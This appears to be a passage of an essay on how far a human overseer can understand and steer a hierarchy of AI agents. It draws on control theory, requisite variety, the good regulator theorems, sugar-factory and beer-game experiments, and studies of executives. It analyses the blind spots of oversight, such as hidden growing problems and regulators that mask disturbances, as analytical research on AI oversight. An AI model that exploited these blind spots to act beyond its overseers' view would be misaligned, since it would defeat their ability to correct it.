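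The system is controllable if some series of instructions can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if someone who knows the equations and the instructions can work out the starting state from the reports. Both properties have a test:

- Put the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions.
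- Stack the rows C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1). The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n.

The first test works because the latest instruction moves the system along B, the effect of the one before it now lies along AB, and so on. The operator can reach only the states that these directions span. The second test applies similar reasoning to the successive reports.

An example system has two quantities, late deliveries and dependence on a few suppliers, both measured as departures from normal. If nobody acts, late deliveries shrink by 10% a week and dependence grows by 10% a week. An instruction shifts both by the same amount, and reports on the system show only late deliveries. In matrix terms, A = diag(0.9, 1.1), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0).

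The controllability matrix has columns (1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the overseer can steer both quantities. The observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), so its rank is only 1. Suppose late deliveries start at 0 and dependence at 1. An instruction of −6.05 one week and +5.445 the next would bring both to 0. But her report already shows late deliveries at 0, so she has no reason to send either instruction, and if dependence had started at its normal level of 0, the same pair would have pushed it to −1.21. She therefore sends nothing and forecasts late deliveries perfectly every week, while dependence grows to 1.1^50, or about 117 times its starting value, after 50 weeks.

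She could not discover this by studying her records. Kalman proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) that the relation between instructions and reports determines only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. Her records fit the rule that next week's late deliveries equal 0.9 times this week's plus the instruction. The rule is correct, and it will fit just as well after a thousand years of data. Specialists have made similar mistakes. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963), Gilbert blamed numerous wrong analyses of stability on descriptions that left out some of the ways a system could move.

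Suppose her report also includes dependence with a small weight, so that C = (1, 0.01). The rank rises to 2, and she can now calculate dependence exactly from two successive reports by subtracting 0.9 times the first from the second and multiplying the difference by 500. But an error of 0.05 in each report can make the result wrong by almost 48. The rank test has only a yes-or-no result, so passing it may be of little use to someone who reads rounded figures.

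The opposite failure is also possible. With B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1), the overseer can work out everything but has no influence over dependence.

These tests assume fixed, linear equations that the overseer knows. An agent hierarchy doesn't meet that assumption, so nobody could certify a real one with a rank test. Its agents change whenever someone updates them, and they may respond to a new instruction by changing how they work, a difficulty that economists call the Lucas critique. The warning still holds, because it needs only one counterexample. Accurate forecasts and effective instructions can coexist with a growing hidden problem even in a system with only two quantities and constant rates, so an overseer can't treat them as proof of safety in a far more complicated system.

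### Requisite variety

Ashby asked how much control a small regulator can have over a large system, and he began with a game. A disturbance determines a row in a table, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, the regulator needs a different column for each row in which it produces the same outcome. With three columns, it can produce any one outcome in at most three rows, so nine rows lead to at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

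He called this the law of requisite variety, and he also proved it for quantities that fluctuate all the time. That version uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions identify one of them. H(E|R) is the uncertainty that remains about E once R is known. Let D be the disturbances, R the regulator's responses and E the outcomes. The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that a fixed response leaves the outcomes at least as uncertain as the disturbances. Then

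H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The regulator does best when the disturbance fully determines its response, so that H(R|D) = 0 and

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If the disturbances carry 20 bits and the regulator's responses only 5, at least 15 bits of unwanted variation remain in the outcome, however well the regulator is designed.

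In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the divisions' combined variety. Even if he knew everything, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. An overseer at the top of an agent hierarchy has the same problem, and adding signallers helps her only until she runs out of time to listen. Ashby concluded that even Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, but he left this for the future to test.

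Ashby's account of control allows for dictators who give orders to other people. If a regulator can force any outcome whatever the disturbance, then whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome. An overseer who chooses one target from a thousand sends about 10 bits, and the agents below her supply the variety needed to reach it. This is a good argument for delegation and fits the optimistic case, but it assumes that the agents are near-perfect regulators, that they accept her target, and that the target covers everything she cares about.

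Delegation also has a drawback that Ashby noticed. A good regulator stops disturbances from reaching the thing it protects, which also blocks information about them. A person in a room with a perfect air conditioner and drawn blinds can't tell what the weather is like outside. Similarly, an overseer whose agents keep every figure on target learns almost nothing from those figures about what the agents had to do to keep them there.

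Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and argues that people who take it for an empirical truth overlook many phenomena that contradict it. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with two actions, moving about at random more or less vigorously. Ashby took much the same view of the law's status, writing that it concerns possible arrangements in a table and owes nothing to experiment. He also extended it to cases in which many disturbances have the same effect. If the system absorbs K bits by itself, the limit becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R). K is large for a bacterium, but nobody knows how large it is for an agent hierarchy. Many of the hierarchy's wrong decisions will cancel out or not matter, so the raw count of decisions greatly overstates what the overseer has to regulate.

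### Nearly decomposable systems

Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity cannot grow, the only real hope is to find that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. If the price of fuel drives a million decisions, for example, that one number may account for them all. He added that most things in the world have no effect on most other things, as when turning a page doesn't change the lights.

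Herbert Simon turned this observation into a theory in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the connections within its parts are strong and the connections between them are weak but not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through their aggregate behaviour.

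His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

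Near-decomposability would make an overseer's work much easier. The retailer's 111,110 agents form about 6.2 billion pairs, and any pair might interact. If the firm is nearly decomposable, she can treat it as ten departments, which form only 45 pairs, and follow each department through a few summary figures. The firm would also be easier to change. Simon compared two safes, each with ten dials of a hundred settings. Opening an ordinary one by trial and error takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, opening the safe takes an average of 500 attempts.

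Simon admitted that near decomposability is a strong property that vanishingly few imaginable systems have, though he thought it common among those we actually meet. His evidence included economies, in which the price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods and some general averages, but he had to make an exception for consumption, which has strong links to almost everything. *Complex systems* (2011) adds the case of a business lobby that influences both a government department and a healthcare company without being part of either. According to the introduction to a reprint of Simon's article, *The architecture of complexity*, real systems have many such cross-cutting connections, and Simon could only hope they matter less than the others. Simon also acknowledged that important systems that are complex without being hierarchical may largely escape our observation and understanding.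 If so, the systems we know about could be a biased sample.

An agent hierarchy may not be nearly decomposable, even though each agent takes its tasks from the one above. Simon attributed near decomposability in human organisations partly to the fact that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, whereas a software agent could exchange messages with a thousand others at once. Agents built on the same underlying model may also share a flaw without exchanging any messages, and limiting communication between them would do little to prevent this.

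The thermometers also rely on differences within a room dying away, which physics guarantees because heat flows from warm cubicles to cool ones. An organisation has no such guarantee. If agents copy one another's bad habits, a difference within a department can grow, like the hidden quantity in Kalman's system, and the department's average may barely move until the difference is large. An overseer would have to measure whether a particular hierarchy is nearly decomposable, for example by disturbing a single department and seeing how much the others change.

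### Whether a good regulator needs a model

A well-known theorem appears to support the idea that an overseer who can keep a system on course understands it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system with events S, a regulator with responses R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z.

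Conant and Ashby's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it was not optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is then a mapping that assigns one response to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

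John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this result is much weaker than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests. A device that copied the system's state to its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. An owner could satisfy the theorem with a one-line rule, such as ordering five per cent less whenever spoilage is high. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, although they considered those unnecessarily complex. A later paper, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, relaxes part of the set-up by allowing chance to affect the outcomes. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that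 perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement result about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully.

Wentworth's repair gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model of the system. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in at least two stages, so that it has to store something in between, and it must store no more than it needs. The later information must be able to present enough different problems that any difference in the regulator's beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the early evidence supports. An overseer who faces a varied future is roughly in this position, though no human makes the best possible decisions.

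The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved something close to the opposite in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that an AI agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a large set of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. This model converges to the true one as the agent's performance approaches the optimum.

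The following year, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in a fixed environment. Researchers still use "world model" in several senses, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent can handle goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can then recover each probability with an error of at most

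√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate the probability. For an event with P = 50%, an agent that handles goals of 51 steps with δ = 0.1 must have the probability right to within about 11 percentage points. With 5,001 steps, the margin falls to about one point. For a rare event with P = 1%, the 51-step agent could be wrong by two points, so it might act as if the event never happened. A very capable agent may therefore contain no information about the rare faults that sampling also tends to miss.

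Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent performs perfectly, its behavior gives no information about the probabilities. This explains how the owner can control spoilage without understanding her firm, since her rule deals with one quantity, one step at a time. She would need to be able to predict the firm to steer it through many long and varied plans.

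The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent sees in full, with fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents. The assumptions of fixed probabilities and reversible changes remain doubtful for the world in which an agent hierarchy works. Suppliers and customers change their habits, and a farmer who has sold his land can't undo the sale.

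If the result holds even roughly, a hierarchy that can carry out long and varied plans contains a great deal of knowledge about its surroundings, which somebody could in principle extract. This supports the optimistic case, because the assistant would have something to report. But the extracted model would be a table of probabilities, and for surroundings with just twenty on-or-off features it would have about a trillion entries for each possible action. It would also describe only the agents' surroundings, not how the agents divide the work. And if the owner can steer the firm only with her assistant's help, the theorem implies only that the two of them together have a model. She could approve the assistant's plans one step at a time without knowing any of it herself.

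## Laboratory experiments on controlling systems one cannot explain

Psychologists have studied people who steer a system without understanding it since the 1970s. In the best-known experiments, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control small simulated systems on a computer, one of them a sugar factory. In each round the player hired between 100 and 1,200 workers, in steps of 100, and then saw how much sugar the factory had made. The goal was to bring output to a target, usually 9,000 tons, and keep it there. The players did not know that the computer followed this rule:

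output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

Workforce is measured in hundreds of people and output in thousands of tons. The noise is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and output is limited to the range 1 to 12.

The game starts with 600 workers and 6,000 tons. Suppose a player wants 9,000 tons and hires 900 people. Leaving out the noise, she gets 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. She cuts the workforce to 700 and gets 14 − 12 = 2, or 2,000 tons. She goes back to 900, and the rule gives 18 − 2 = 16, which the computer caps at 12. Each of her decisions would make sense in an ordinary factory, but here they make output swing between too much and too little. Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the right workforce is halfway between the last output and the target. After an output of 12,000 tons she should hire 1,000 or 1,100 people,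 and after 1,000 tons only 500.

After the game, players answered written questions about the system. In one, they had a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and had to say what would happen if they now hired 900. Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering the questions. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to think aloud while they played. Thinking aloud without the explanation had no effect. According to Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, many players protested that they could not put their method into words, while others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the amount of sugar.

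Broadbent and Aston had reported something similar in 1978 for teams of managers running a model of the British economy. The teams' decisions improved with practice, but their members got no better at answering questions about how the economy worked. Broadbent, FitzGerald and Broadbent (1986), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge in the control of complex systems*, again found that people could learn to control a simulated economy without becoming able to explain it. They suggested that players build something like a look-up table in memory, which matches each situation to a response that worked before.

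The players' control was far from perfect, however. Dienes and Fahey had 20 adults play two blocks of 40 rounds and counted a round as a success if output came within 1,000 tons of the target. The players averaged 8.2 successes in the first block and 13.0 in the second. Hiring workers at random would have produced about 5 successes per block, and always using the halfway rule would have produced about 33. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports a study of 38 students in which successes rose only from 7.6 to 9.1 in blocks of 30 rounds, which could have been chance. The players had learned something they couldn't state, but the rule "hire halfway between what you just made and what you want" would have more than doubled their successes if they had known how to use it.

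### What the players had learned

Several researchers doubt that the players' knowledge was as hidden as it seemed. Buchner and colleagues argued that the written questions put good players at a disadvantage. The factory has twelve levels of output and twelve possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations. A good player stays near the target and sees few of them, while a bad player moves erratically and sees many. The questions are drawn from all 144, so the bad player has more experience to draw on. Consistent with this account, players in the second block who saw more combinations had fewer successes (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37).

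Their second experiment, with 81 students, complicates the account because seeing more of the system did not lead to more correct answers. Half of the students got a new target in every block, so they went through about 40 different combinations, while the others went through 31. The students with changing targets answered about 8 of 24 questions correctly, compared with nearly 10 for the others.

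Other studies found that people could explain more than Berry and Broadbent's players could. Shanks and Dickinson (1991) cite experiments by Sanderson in which performance and verbal reports sometimes agreed. *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) reports that, after relatively few rounds, some people began to develop knowledge they could put into words. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, found that players who did better in a management game also wrote better accounts of how it worked. He attributed this to the game's complexity, since its feedback kept changing and routine responses would not work. If he is right, the sugar factory may be a poor guide to large systems because it is so simple.

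People may also be able to control a system some time before they can explain how. In 1989 Stanley and colleagues asked players after every ten rounds to say how to perform the task, and gave transcripts of these instructions to novices. Novices benefited only from instructions that players gave about 40 rounds after their own control had improved. An overseer who has just learned to handle a system might therefore be unable to train a successor or justify her decisions to a board until later. The psychologist Adrian Banks points out that knowledge people can't put into words may serve individuals well but hinder groups, whose members have to discuss what to do. If the retailer's owner hired fifty people to watch her agents, they would have this difficulty at their weekly meetings.

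What players learned also depended on their instructions. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, used another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks, in which a player exchanges remarks with a computer character whose mood ranges from very rude to loving and follows the same equation as sugar output. Players told to keep the character in a particular mood learned individual cases, as in earlier studies. Those told to look for the pattern learned the rule and could state it. They could also apply it to a sugar factory of similar difficulty, which the others could not. A manager who has to hit a target every quarter is in much the same position as the players who learned only cases. To understand the system, she would have to spend some quarters experimenting, and the firm would have to accept the results.

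Dienes and Fahey tested in 1995 whether players relied on remembered cases. After people had run the factory, the researchers showed them situations, such as a workforce of 400 and an output of 8,000 tons, and asked how many workers to hire next. The players did well in situations where they had previously succeeded, and tended to repeat the response that had worked. In new situations they did no better than chance. In the later experiment with 20 adults, players also did better on familiar levels of output (26% correct) than on unfamiliar ones (7% correct). They were no more likely to answer correctly when they recognised a level. The players were using cases they could not necessarily remember having seen, so a quiz about past decisions would have underestimated what they had learned.

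Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, think that players learn habits instead of cases. A player might repeat a workforce that has just worked, or raise it sharply whenever output is too low, and gradually favour whichever habit succeeds more often. Fum and Stocco's evidence comes from players whose target changed halfway through from 3,000 tons to 9,000. These players averaged 8.7 successes at the new target, compared with 7.3 for beginners and 9.3 for people who had practised at 9,000 tons all along. If they had relied on remembered cases, their practice at 3,000 tons should have been nearly useless. A computer model that used only simple habits came close to all of these scores.

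On either account, the players learned from what happened after they acted. In Berry's 1991 experiments, people who watched somebody else run the factory before taking over did no better than complete beginners, and watching twice as long did not help. Even people who had made all the decisions while the experimenter typed them in did poorly when they later had to decide and type, though perhaps only because the two situations felt different. Watching did help with an easier version of the conversation task, in which the character's mood depended directly on the player's latest remark.

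These results suggest that the owner of the retail chain may learn little about how to run the firm from reading particular decisions. When she reads 200 decisions from yesterday's log, she is in much the same position as Berry's observers, who watched other people run the factory. She usually sees what an agent decided but not what came of it, so she can't learn which responses work. Unlike the people Berry's observers watched, her agents record their reasons, and she could learn the rules they follow from those reasons, especially if the rules are simple. But she would probably get a better feel for running the firm by making some of the decisions herself and following them to their results. Even then, she should not expect that feel to carry over to situations she has never met.

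### Delays and feedback

In the easier version of the conversation task, players could state the rule and handle new situations. In the harder version, the character responded to the remark before last, and this one-round delay was enough to make the rule hard to find. Telling players to look for the rule made them worse at controlling the character. Real organisations have much longer delays, with many more things happening in the meantime.

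The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built a simulated town, Lohhausen, to study how people control a system they cannot explain. As he describes in *The Logic of Failure*, 48 participants each governed the town as mayor for ten simulated years, over eight sessions. They had nearly dictatorial powers over its taxes, housing and municipal watch factory, and the model contained more than 2,000 linked variables. Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it, and their intelligence test scores did not predict which. Successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and checked whether their measures had worked. Unsuccessful ones tended to switch from problem to problem or concentrate on one they felt able to solve, and many treated their first guess about the town as fact.

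Nobody knows the best possible result in Lohhausen, so Dörner could compare mayors only with one another. He also could not tell whether asking "why" made mayors successful or whether capable people ask it more often. In another of his experiments, people regulated the temperature of a cold store with a dial that worked only after a delay. Many kept turning the dial before the last change had taken effect, so the temperature swung up and down, much as the player's output did in the sugar factory.

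The beer distribution game allows this kind of error to be measured in dollars. John Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reported results from the game, in which four people run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each of them receives orders from the player below, ships what is in stock, and orders more from the player above. Deliveries arrive about four weeks after they are ordered. Each case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case ordered but not yet supplied costs a dollar a week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which changes once, from four cases a week to eight.

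The eleven teams Sterman analysed ran up an average cost of $2,028, about ten times the $204 they would have incurred with a good fixed ordering rule. Orders swung more widely the farther a player was from the customer, and the factory's swung the most. Many players blamed customers for wildly changing demand and were surprised to learn that it had changed only once.

The players' main error was to forget about beer that they had already ordered. Suppose a retailer is ten cases short and orders ten extra. Nothing arrives for four weeks, and each week the shelf looks just as empty, so he orders ten more. By the time the first delivery comes, he has ordered 40 cases to fill a gap of ten. When Sterman fitted a decision rule to the players' orders, he found that they gave the beer on its way only about a third of the weight they gave to the beer in stock. Unlike the dependence on suppliers in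 the example of controllability and observability, this information was not hidden. The players had written down every order themselves but did not use what they had written.

An honest report might not have helped these players. In a later version of the game, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the range and likelihood of customers' orders, and the swings persisted. Showing players one another's stocks reduced the swings only somewhat. A computer can easily keep track of beer on order, so an assistant that placed the orders itself would avoid this error. The player would save most of the money but learn little about supply chains.

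*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) lists what managers would need in order to invest as well as economic theory often assumes. They would have to know their firm's costs, and either all future contingencies, the probabilities of those contingencies, or the structure of the economy that produces them. They would also have to use this knowledge to solve an extremely complex problem. An assistant could do much of this for them, but it could not make them notice that they needed help. The players who blamed their customers did not suspect that they had misunderstood anything.

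### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, measured how much people overrate their ability to explain things. In their first experiment, 16 Yale graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

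Further experiments found the same drop among undergraduates and for natural phenomena such as tides. It was much smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and it did not appear for procedures or the plots of films. People seem to know roughly how well they can bake biscuits or retell a story, but not how well they can explain a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing a thing's parts for knowing how they work together. People also seldom discover that they can't explain a device such as a lock, because they rarely have to explain one.

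The first samples were small and came from one elite university, and participants may have lowered their ratings after a hard question partly out of embarrassment. But other researchers have found the effect many times since. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reports it for public policies such as a carbon trading scheme, which is closer than a zip to the kind of system a minister has to oversee.

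In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) described invented natural phenomena to people, telling some that scientists fully understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not yet understand it. No one received an explanation. People who thought that scientists understood the phenomenon still rated their own understanding slightly higher, provided that the scientists' knowledge was available to the public. This finding is more worrying for the optimistic case. The owner of the retail chain may similarly feel that she understands her firm because her assistant does. The outsider's what-if questions would correct her, as would having to write an explanation before reading the assistant's.

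### Learning through AI answers

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test directly what people learn when an AI system gives them the answers. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. Some people learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from an AI summary, and others from ordinary web links. Everyone then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had read the summary reported shallower knowledge and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less willing to follow it. The difference remained even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts.

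Melumad and Yun mostly measured what people wrote and how they felt about their knowledge, so a short piece of advice could partly reflect low effort rather than ignorance. An amateur gardener also has less reason to examine a summary closely than an owner whose firm depends on it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge more directly, in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only books, while those who had used the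 hinting version did about as well as the book group. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among adults. They had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Programmers who used it to ask how things worked did better than those who let it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may just have been more interested. The experiment lasted about an hour and studied people acquiring a skill rather than overseers losing one they already have.

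AI can also make people misjudge how well they have done. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test using ChatGPT. They solved about three more problems than people without AI had in an earlier study, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Because that comparison is between two separate studies, the size of the improvement is less certain than the overestimate.

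People can still learn from AI. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more from the tutor, typically in less time. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time instead of simply giving them solutions. This result and the one from the hinting chatbot in Turkey suggest that what people learn depends largely on whether the AI leaves them some of the thinking to do. People who make the optimistic case usually imagine somebody asking a question and getting an answer, which is the arrangement that had the worst results in these experiments. An owner could ask her assistant to teach her instead, but she would have to want a lesson when she could just get the answer.

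### From small simulations to real systems

The sugar factory experiment shows that people can gain some control over a system without being able to explain it. Success at steering an agent hierarchy would therefore not by itself show that the overseer understands it. An hour of play by students cannot establish how often people in real organisations control systems they cannot explain.

Control through remembered cases depends on the factory's small size. A player who has seen 30 or 40 of its 144 combinations has seen a good part of what it can do. The twenty high-or-low factors behind the retailer's spoilage have over a million combinations. Seeing each one once, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take six years and leave no time to try different responses. This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many combinations never occur in practice and experienced people learn to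 treat similar ones alike. But the players did poorly in new situations, which suggests that long experience may not protect people in a crisis.

Sterman's players wasted about nine-tenths of what they spent on stock in the beer game, but the share that real managers waste could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because the players were new to their roles, could not speak to one another and had no software to help them. A real firm has a strong reason to keep count of the goods it has on order, and many firms use software to do it. The share could be larger because real managers face difficulties that the game leaves out. The game's rules stay the same throughout, whereas suppliers, customers and AI agents change their behaviour in response to what a manager does. When a game ends, the experimenter can also tell the players what it would have cost to play well. The owner of the retail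 chain never gets that figure, so she could pay ten times too much for years and think it was the normal cost of running a large firm.

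## What studies of executives show about how well they know their firms

Chief executives have long run firms they did not understand in detail, and most of those firms get by. Some people conclude that overseers of AI agents can also manage without detailed understanding. That conclusion depends on how much the executives did understand, which researchers have partly tested. They have shadowed chief executives, quizzed managers about their own businesses, checked finance chiefs' forecasts, and measured what happens to a firm while its chief executive is in hospital. Nobody has tested the same executives on all four senses of understanding, so the evidence comes from different people in different countries and decades.

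### The decisions that reach the top

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg followed five American chief executives for a week each and recorded every meeting, call and letter. He reported in *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973) that half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. They spent 78% of their time talking and listening. They received 40 routine reports during those five weeks and responded immediately to two. They preferred gossip and hearsay, which were more current. The sample was tiny, but Mintzberg observed the executives directly instead of relying on their memories.

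*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) draws on a much larger record. Porter and Nohria trained the assistants of 27 chief executives to log the executives' time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for about three months, which produced nearly 60,000 hours of data. The firms' revenue averaged $13.1 billion. According to Fortune (2018), the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 61% of that time face to face. Associations Now (2018) reported that they averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their work time, so the average meeting lasted about 73 minutes. They spent a quarter of their time reviewing departments and business units, according to The Official Board's *How do CEOs manage their time?* (2019). They spent only about 6% of their time with rank-and-file employees and 3% with customers.

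These executives clearly heard about particular decisions. A quarter of a 62.5-hour week is more than fifteen hours, which is enough time for many cases to come up. But the people who present a business unit at its review choose which cases to include. Like the owner of the retail chain, a chief executive would probably know the year's largest contracts much better than decisions chosen at random.

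It is not obvious that a chief executive should try to see more of her firm. In *CEO behavior and firm performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used a machine learning algorithm to sort the executives into two types. "Leaders" held high-level meetings that brought several departments together, while "managers" met people from core departments individually. In an earlier version of the study, Prat, Hansen and colleagues associated managers' behaviour with visits to plants and one-to-one meetings with production staff or suppliers. Firms that hired leaders performed better, so the chief executives who got closest to particular decisions tended to run less productive firms.

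Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference in productivity to firms having a type of executive that doesn't suit them. They do not conclude that leaders are better for every firm, so the result doesn't mean that visiting the factory is a mistake. A diary also records whom an executive met but not what she learned, and she might spend a morning on the shop floor and learn nothing.

### What managers believe about their own firms

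Executives see plenty of totals and averages, but earlier researchers had found that aggregate patterns were not what they knew best. William Starbuck, an organisation theorist, recalls in a slide headed *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions* that he and John Mezias started from the idea that the old studies had to be wrong. They asked executive MBA students, who are working managers studying part-time, factual questions about their businesses and markets.

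About 35% of the answers were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% were too low by between 75% and 100%, and 24% were too high by between 200% and 4,800%. If the right answer was $100 million, the second group said $25 million or less, and the third said between $300 million and $4.9 billion. Starbuck (2004), in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*, adds that experience didn't make people more accurate, and that people whose job was to know a thing were no more likely to be right about it than anyone else. He also cites a 1976 review by Roy Payne and Derek Pugh, covering scores of studies, which found that members' beliefs about their firm's structure and culture correlated only very weakly with researchers' measurements.

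A manager whose answer is wrong by 4,800% may not believe it, and may have written down any number to fill a blank on a form. In a second study, at one very large firm, between 40% and 80% of the managers said "I don't know", which is better than a wild guess because a manager who knows that she lacks a figure can ask for it. Chief executives might also do better than the participants, who were managers of many kinds. When Mezias and Starbuck (2003) published their results in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, they noted how few such studies existed, and that has not changed much since.

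Errors about totals may also do less harm than they seem to. In *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, Sutcliffe and Weber (2003) surveyed top teams about their markets and compared the answers with their firms' later results. Firms with moderately accurate executives did better than those with very accurate or very inaccurate ones. Accuracy takes time that executives could spend on other work, which might explain why the best-informed did worse. But the comparison can't establish this, since firms in trouble may study their markets more closely.

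Managers' ratings of how well their firms are run have essentially no correlation with the scores interviewers give the firms' management practices, according to *Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?* (Sadun, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2017). Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues have surveyed more than 12,000 firms in 34 countries. Interviewers ask managers open questions about practices, such as what happens when somebody misses a target, and score each answer from 1 to 5. The managers don't know they are being scored. At the end, the interviewer asks them to rate the firm's management from 1 to 10, excluding their own work.

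The interviewers' scores might be wrong too, but firms that score highly tend to be more productive and profitable. Managers' ratings of their own firms predict neither productivity nor profitability. Most of the manufacturing interviews were with plant managers, who have little chance to see how other firms work. A manager can know every figure about her plant and still rate it wrongly if she doesn't know what is normal elsewhere, and the owner who overpaid for years without noticing had the same problem.

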